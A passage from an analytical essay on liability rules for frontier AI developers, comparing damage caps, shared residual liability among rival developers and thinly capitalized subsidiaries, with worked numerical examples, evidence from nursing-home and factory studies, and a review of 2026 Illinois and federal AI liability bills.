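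Insurance could not cover all the damages from the largest AI accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) assumes that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages. If they paid the full $20 billion after a $50 billion accident, the company and its shareholders would still have to pay about $30 billion.

Hansmann and Kraakman left the question open because they thought the answer depended on facts that were hard to establish. But they concluded that the defenders of limited liability now had to justify it.

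### Making other developers pay

A catastrophe could cost more than a developer and all its shareholders could pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the other frontier developers cover the shortfall. Friedman bases the proposal on the state associations that make surviving insurance companies pay claims against one that has failed.

Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed. If an accident did $50 billion of harm and the company responsible could pay only $10 billion, the others would owe the remaining $40 billion. Three rivals that accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining risk would pay $20 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion.

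Under Friedman's plan, a developer would owe a smaller share as it became less risky, unlike American reactor owners, whose payments for each other's accidents don't fall when they reduce their own risk. Developers would also have reason to watch their rivals, agree on safety standards and share tools that make models safer.

How the law affected a developer's own care would depend on how it measured risk. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A company that spent $100 million on better safeguards would owe the same share as before unless the formula also accounted for them.

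The obvious worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own money. The company would still lose everything it has, as it would today. It already avoids paying for harm beyond that amount, which victims now bear. Under the plan, rivals would pay instead, and they know the technology and could put pressure on a reckless competitor.

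Friedman has some doubts about waiting until a developer is bankrupt to make its rivals contribute, because the developer's failure might interrupt valuable safety work or let a less careful company buy its models. A law could instead require the contributions earlier and treat them as a loan that the developer responsible for the harm must repay.

Rivals might be least able to pay when victims needed the money, because an accident that turned customers and investors against AI would reduce the value of every developer at once. Some disasters would also cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

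#### What the plan would do with a thin subsidiary

Friedman's article does not discuss subsidiaries, and a second Friedman piece, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, treats membership in the scheme as a separate design question. The membership rules could determine whether the plan discourages or rewards companies with few assets.

Suppose a parent with $50 billion owns a training company with $100 million, and the training company causes $20 billion of harm. If the law counts only the training company's assets, that company pays its $100 million and rivals owe the remaining $19.9 billion. The parent loses only the $100 million company. Victims are much better off than they would be today, but the parent is no more careful, and competitors that kept their own assets exposed pay for the accident.

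The parent could benefit a second time when a rival caused an accident. If the training company's share of a $40 billion shortfall was 20%, it would owe $8 billion but could pay only $100 million. The other developers or the victims would bear the remaining $7.9 billion.

Both problems would largely disappear if the law treated a developer and its affiliates as one company, using a definition like the one in SB 53. The parent would then have to pay the whole $20 billion for its subsidiary's accident before its rivals paid anything, and it would owe the full $8 billion for a rival's accident. Independent contractors would still be a problem, because they might have no wealthy affiliate.

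Rivals would have good reason to demand such a rule, and unlike most accident victims, they would have the lawyers and technical knowledge to challenge a suspicious structure. They might also want guarantees from parent companies, as the insurers of American reactors did. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that offers no guarantee, but under Friedman's plan, developers would have to pay for a rival's accident whether or not the rival's parent had promised anything. The law itself would therefore have to require the guarantee.

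## An explicit cap compared with a thin subsidiary

SB 1047's affiliate clause and Friedman's plan were designed to raise more money for victims than the responsible company owns. A legislature could instead set a liability cap low enough that a developer would not bother to divide itself. A thinly capitalized subsidiary already works like a cap, except that the parent chooses the amount. A parent that puts $1 billion into a training company limits its loss from an accident to $1 billion, unless a court makes it pay more. Under a legal cap of $10 billion, a parent that did the training itself could lose ten times as much.

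### When would a parent keep the work?

Suppose a developer is strictly liable for harm from an AI system that has a yearly chance *p* of causing an accident. The parent company is rich enough to pay for all the harm. It can run the system itself, or it can put the system in a subsidiary with assets *S*, which costs *K* a year in duplicated management, more expensive borrowing and lost control. The law caps damages at *C*, which is more than *S* but less than the harm.

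If the group takes the same care either way, it expects to lose *pC* a year by keeping the system in the parent and *pS + K* by separating it. It therefore keeps the system in the parent when

*C ≤ S + K/p.*

The last term is the average amount the group would spend on separation between one accident and the next. If *p* is 1% and separation costs $100 million a year, the group would spend $10 billion over an average of 100 years. With $1 billion in the subsidiary, the highest cap that keeps the system in the parent is $11 billion. The table assumes that an accident would do $50 billion of harm.

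| Legal cap | Yearly cost in the parent | Yearly cost with a subsidiary | Group's choice | Money at stake in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $110 million | Subsidiary | $1 billion |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $110 million | Subsidiary | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $110 million | Parent | $10 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $5 million | $105 million | Parent | $0.5 billion |

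Under unlimited liability, the group would separate the hazardous business into a subsidiary and risk only $1 billion. The $10 billion cap leaves the group with more to lose, although it removes liability for $40 billion of the harm. A $20 billion cap changes nothing, because the group still separates. A $0.5 billion cap is worse than separation, because the group risks less than the $1 billion it would have risked through a subsidiary.

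The result depends heavily on what separation costs. If it costs nothing, the group separates under any cap above $1 billion, so no cap can improve on unlimited liability. If it costs more than $490 million a year, the group keeps the system in the parent even with unlimited liability, and a cap only reduces what the group has to lose. Separation might cost a developer very little if it moved only its sales contracts into a new company, but would cost much more if it handed over its researchers. A group that already keeps its AI business in a separate company for tax or debt reasons may save nothing by bringing it back into the parent.

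The threshold also depends on how dangerous the system is. If the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1%, the threshold is $101 billion, so the group would not separate even without a cap. If the chance is 5%, the threshold is $3 billion. A single $10 billion cap could therefore keep a fairly safe developer from separating while the most dangerous developers separated anyway. The formula leaves out the parent's future profits, which an accident could destroy under either structure, giving the parent another reason to be careful.

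### If the subsidiary would be less careful

The assumption of equal care favours the cap. Suppose instead that the yearly chance of an accident is 2%, and that a precaution costing $50 million a year would lower it to 1%. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, ten times its cost. A subsidiary with $1 billion would save only $10 million a year in expected liability, so it would not buy the precaution. Separation would then cost the group $20 million in expected liability and $100 million in running costs, or $120 million a year.

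- **Cap below $5 billion:** The parent keeps the system but skips the precaution, which would save it less than $50 million.
- **Cap between $5 billion and $7 billion:** The parent keeps the system and buys the precaution.
- **Cap above $7 billion:** The group moves the system to the subsidiary, which skips the precaution.

The $10 billion cap that worked in the first example now fails. A legislature would have to set the cap within a fairly narrow range without knowing what separation costs, what the precaution costs or how likely an accident is. The developer knows more about all three and would benefit from a low cap, so it has reason to exaggerate how easily it could divide itself.

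Negligence rules weaken the case for a cap. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for frontier developers. Under that rule, the parent in the example can avoid liability by spending $50 million a year on proper care. Separation costs $120 million, so the parent keeps the system and pays for that care even without a cap.

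However, a court might wrongly find a careful parent careless, so the parent still has some expected liability. With these numbers, it would separate only if the chance of such a mistake was above 14%. A cap is therefore most useful under strict liability, or where careful companies have good reason to distrust the courts.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and concludes that regulation is needed alongside liability. A cap would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a developer could still owe billions of dollars for harm from a risk it had documented.

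### When courts sometimes reach the parent

So far the subsidiary has protected the parent completely. Now let *q* be the chance that a court makes the parent pay whatever the subsidiary cannot. Separation protects the group from only part of the bill, and the highest cap that keeps the system in the parent rises to

*S + K/[p(1 − q)].*

The table uses the first example again, where the level of care is the same in both structures. The last column gives the average amount the group would lose in an accident if the law set no cap.

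| Chance that the parent must pay | Highest cap that prevents separation | Average loss with unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $13.5 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 50% | $21 billion | $25.5 billion |
| 80% | No cap needed | $50 billion |

Unlimited liability stops causing separation once *q* reaches about 80%, but it can be better than a cap at much lower values. When *q* is 50%, the group still sets up the subsidiary but has $25.5 billion at stake on average, compared with $21 billion under the best cap. With these numbers, when *q* is above about 29%, unlimited liability leaves more at stake on average than any cap that prevents separation, except when *q* is between 71% and 80%.

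A rule on affiliates can therefore do better than a cap even if it fails most of the time. SB 1047's clause might have usually failed against a well-advised parent company and still have given developers more to lose than a cap would have.

But victims also care how certain payment is, which averages don't show. If they had a 50% chance of reaching the parent's assets, they might collect all $50 billion or only $1 billion, probably after years of litigation. Under a $21 billion cap, they could count on that amount if the parent had it.

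### Differences besides the amount

A cap and a subsidiary can limit a group's loss to the same figure and still work quite differently.

| | Legal cap | Thinly capitalized subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The legislature, in public | The parent, which can lower it later by taking money out |
| What victims can collect | Up to the cap, if the company has the money or insurance | The subsidiary's assets and any insurance |
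| Insurance | The law can require cover up to the cap | The subsidiary has little reason to buy any unless the law requires it |
| Other companies in the group | Protected only if the law says so | Protected unless they are liable for their own conduct or a court disregards the separation |

#### Insurance

A cap does not provide any money by itself. If a developer with $1 billion in assets has a $10 billion cap and no insurance, its victims can still collect only $1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act deals with this by combining its cap on reactor owners' liability with compulsory insurance.

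A legislature could also require insurance without capping liability, because an insurance policy has its own limit. If every developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, victims of the subsidiary with $1 billion could collect $11 billion, the same as under the highest cap that prevented separation in the first example. If its premium reflected the quality of its safety work, the subsidiary would also have a reason to be careful. Developers that had not divided themselves would remain liable for all $50 billion.

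Insurers would have to be willing to sell that much cover and able to judge a developer's safety. If they could not judge it, compulsory insurance would still compensate victims but might make developers less careful, as Shavell showed.

#### Affiliates

A badly worded cap could encourage the corporate splits it was meant to prevent. If it protected only the company that trained a model, victims could still bring unlimited claims against a parent whose own staff had supervised the work, which would give the parent a reason to supervise less. If the cap applied to each company separately, a group with three liable companies might pay $30 billion for one accident instead of $10 billion, but only if each company had enough money.

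The simplest solution is one cap per accident for the whole group, with every affiliate liable up to that amount. The parent would then owe $10 billion however little it had put in the subsidiary. But a legislature that could enforce this rule could also make affiliates liable for the full $50 billion, so it would need a reason for the cap other than preventing separation, such as making large investments less risky.

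#### Exceptions

Caps often do not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke safety rules. Suppose a $10 billion cap has a 10% chance of failing, in which case the parent would owe $50 billion. Its average bill after an accident would then be $14 billion, above the $11 billion threshold, so it would still separate. To prevent separation, the legislature would have to lower the cap to about $6.7 billion or remove the exception, which would protect the companies that least deserve it.

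### The best case for each

A cap makes most sense where courts seldom reach parent companies and dividing a developer is costly but not prohibitive. The legislature could limit the cap to developers whose parents guarantee payment and prove they have the money. Victims would have a dependable source of payment, and would not need to show why the group chose its structure or who had directed its engineers. A developer that refused the guarantee would keep unlimited liability.

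Some developers would refuse to give the guarantee, because a subsidiary with $1 billion would be cheaper. The law would have to require the guarantee to be sure of getting it, and a required guarantee would protect victims with or without a cap.

One argument for unlimited liability with affiliate rules is that nobody has to choose a figure. A legislature may set the wrong cap or leave it unchanged for decades. Texas still requires the same blanket bonds from oil operators as it did in 1991. Unlimited liability also gives a parent a reason to contain the largest accidents. If a precaution reduced the harm from an accident from $50 billion to $20 billion, a parent with a $10 billion cap would gain nothing from it. A parent that had to pay in full would save $300 million a year on average if the yearly chance of an accident were 1%.

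Affiliate rules are uncertain, and they do not help if the whole group cannot pay or if an independent contractor did the work. Unlimited liability with a moderately effective affiliate rule and compulsory insurance still looks better than a cap in most of these examples, except where parents can nearly always avoid paying. Jin and Kite-Powell also favoured unlimited liability in a competitive market, although they did not model judgment-proof owners.

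### Damage caps and nursing-home chains

Evidence from American nursing homes suggests that limits on damages can affect who owns a hazardous business. Brickley, Lu and Wedig (2017), in *Malpractice Laws and Incentives to Shield Assets*, studied what happened as lawsuits over neglect and abuse first became more common and then less rewarding.

Several successful lawsuits in the 1990s showed that nursing-home cases could pay for themselves, contrary to what lawyers had long assumed. Claims, settlements and insurance costs then rose sharply in states whose laws favoured plaintiffs. Legal advisers told large chains to sell their homes in those states or reorganize. Between 1998 and 2004, the chains sold many homes there to smaller owners with fewer assets and little or no liability insurance. They also became less likely to give their remaining homes names that linked them to the parent company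 or to each other.

From 2003 to 2006, twelve states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering, which make up a large part of awards in nursing-home cases. If fear of lawsuits had caused the sales, the caps should have slowed or reversed them. Over the next five years, the probability that a home belonged to a large chain rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the earlier trend, and the probability that its name linked it to a chain rose by about six points.

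This is what the formula predicts, because a lower *C* reduces the gain from separation. Brickley and colleagues compared states with and without the new caps, which makes it less likely that a national trend explains the result. But states that limited damages may have changed in other ways at the same time. The caps also covered only one kind of damages, and claims in this business are frequent and small compared with an AI catastrophe. Chains mostly responded by selling to other owners, which a developer with one leading model could not easily do.

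Someone injured in a nursing home may be unable to collect from the large chain that owns it. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski, 2024) examines how nursing homes pay inflated prices to companies with the same owners. These payments take money out of the home, where a malpractice claimant might have been able to collect it. They can also make the home look unprofitable to the public agencies that decide how much it is paid, so avoiding liability is not the only motive. An AI sales company that overpaid its affiliates for chips or a model licence would be doing something similar.

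The caps also affected spending on care. In a second study, *Are firms with ‘deep pockets’ more responsive to tort liability?* (2022), Brickley, Lu and Wedig found that small chains and independent homes barely responded to caps in 11 states between 2000 and 2010. These homes were often judgment-proof and were already less likely to be sued. Large chains, which had more to lose, cut their nursing resources more.

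Together, the two studies show that a cap encouraged wealthy owners to stay in the business, but that those owners then spent less on nursing. The cuts did little apparent harm on four measures of care. Brickley and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier spending had protected the chains from lawsuits without helping residents. These findings are less reassuring for frontier AI, where a catastrophe might be the first clear sign that a developer had cut something important.

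Complete immunity may have been more harmful. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many states protected nursing homes from lawsuits. HealthExec's *Connection uncovered between liability protections and downsizing decisions* describes a study that found less staff time per patient in homes with immunity, almost entirely because nursing aides worked fewer hours. The study covered about 13,000 homes from 2018 to early 2023, according to the medical site epocrates, and the average reduction was about 7.9 staff hours a day per home, or roughly five minutes per resident. States with immunity may have had worse staff shortages for other reasons, so the laws may not explain the whole difference.

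### Damage caps and factory emissions

Evidence from factories is less favourable to caps. *Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand 2016), a graduate essay for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, compared toxic releases in 49 states between 1991 and 2012. Some states had capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim. Two years after a state adopted a cap, releases per factory or other reporting site were about 52% higher than the comparison predicted without one. After three years, they were about 61% higher.

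If large companies create or sell to small ones to avoid damages, a cap should also reduce the number of new small firms. Marchand found no significant effect on small manufacturers' entry, and no significant relationship between the changes in liability law and large manufacturers' entry or exit. The caps may have reduced what firms could lose without changing how they organized themselves, as expected when separation is either very cheap or very expensive.

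The emissions result is too weak to rely on. The essay's figures show that releases were already about 18% higher two years before a state adopted a cap. That difference is more than twice its standard error, which would normally count as statistically significant, though Marchand treats it as insignificant. Something else may have been raising emissions in these states. The essay also uses state averages, which a few very dirty sites can distort, and Marchand acknowledges that it has no measure of how often states inspected and fined polluters.

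Marchand also studied states that had restricted joint and several liability. Releases were about 15% lower three years after the change, and about 4.5% fewer small manufacturers entered. One explanation is that the change exposes small firms to more lawsuits. A wealthy defendant that must pay the whole bill gains nothing by bringing a poor one into the case, but it has a reason to do so if each pays only its own share.

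This doesn't count against making affiliates jointly liable, as SB 1047 would have done, because the explanation concerns unrelated companies. A parent that has to pay for its subsidiary's accidents can change the subsidiary's budget, managers and safety rules, whereas a factory owner has little control over a polluter down the road.

### What the 2026 bills would do

The clearest recent attempt to limit frontier developers' liability would have granted them immunity instead of setting a cap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, concerned "critical harms," such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

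A developer would have owed nothing for such a disaster if it had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, had published a transparency report, and had published and followed a safety protocol. It could skip these steps if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or giving a US agency access to its models for testing.

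For ordinary carelessness, this is equivalent to a cap of zero, whereas a developer with a thinly capitalized subsidiary would at least lose the subsidiary. The bill would also have given careless developers a financial reason not to contain damage approaching $1 billion. A careless developer whose model did $900 million of property damage could have owed all of it, but could have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1 billion.

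The bill did not require insurance. It defined a developer as a person or organization that had trained or started to train a frontier model, and the definition did not mention affiliates. A separate company that only sold access would not have had immunity, which might have encouraged corporate groups to sell models through the company that trained them. Liability for recklessness would have remained unlimited, so a developer that feared being found reckless would still have had a reason to keep its assets elsewhere.

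OpenAI supported the bill, as PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports. The bill made little progress in the Senate, which repeatedly extended the committee deadline and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

A different Illinois bill, SB 315, advanced instead. It requires large developers to publish safety information and undergo annual outside audits, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it gives private individuals no right to sue. Legislators also amended it to make clear that it creates no civil liability, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This is much less than immunity, because the law can leave existing claims in place. By October, Illinois had joined California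 and New York in enacting a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress in September not to give AI developers the liability exemption he said they were asking for. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make creators liable for what they build. The article also mentions that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requested a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. On its face, that waiver would not cover the damages a company owes after an accident. Bessent's argument depends on the liable company being able to pay.

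Several federal proposals would increase liability or clarify it:

- Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. At a hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).
- Senate negotiators were drafting a duty for the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could also have blocked unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that they had not published a text.
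- A House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Its effect on liability would depend on whether the override covered ordinary state accident law, which most victims would have to use. If it did, and the federal duty gave victims no right to sue, the result could be close to immunity even without an immunity clause.

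Hawley's distinction between design and deployment would matter if one company designed a model and a thinly capitalized affiliate deployed it. A court would have to decide which company was reckless, and its decision could determine whether victims were paid. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may take up company liability after January, but EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) does not identify a specific bill.
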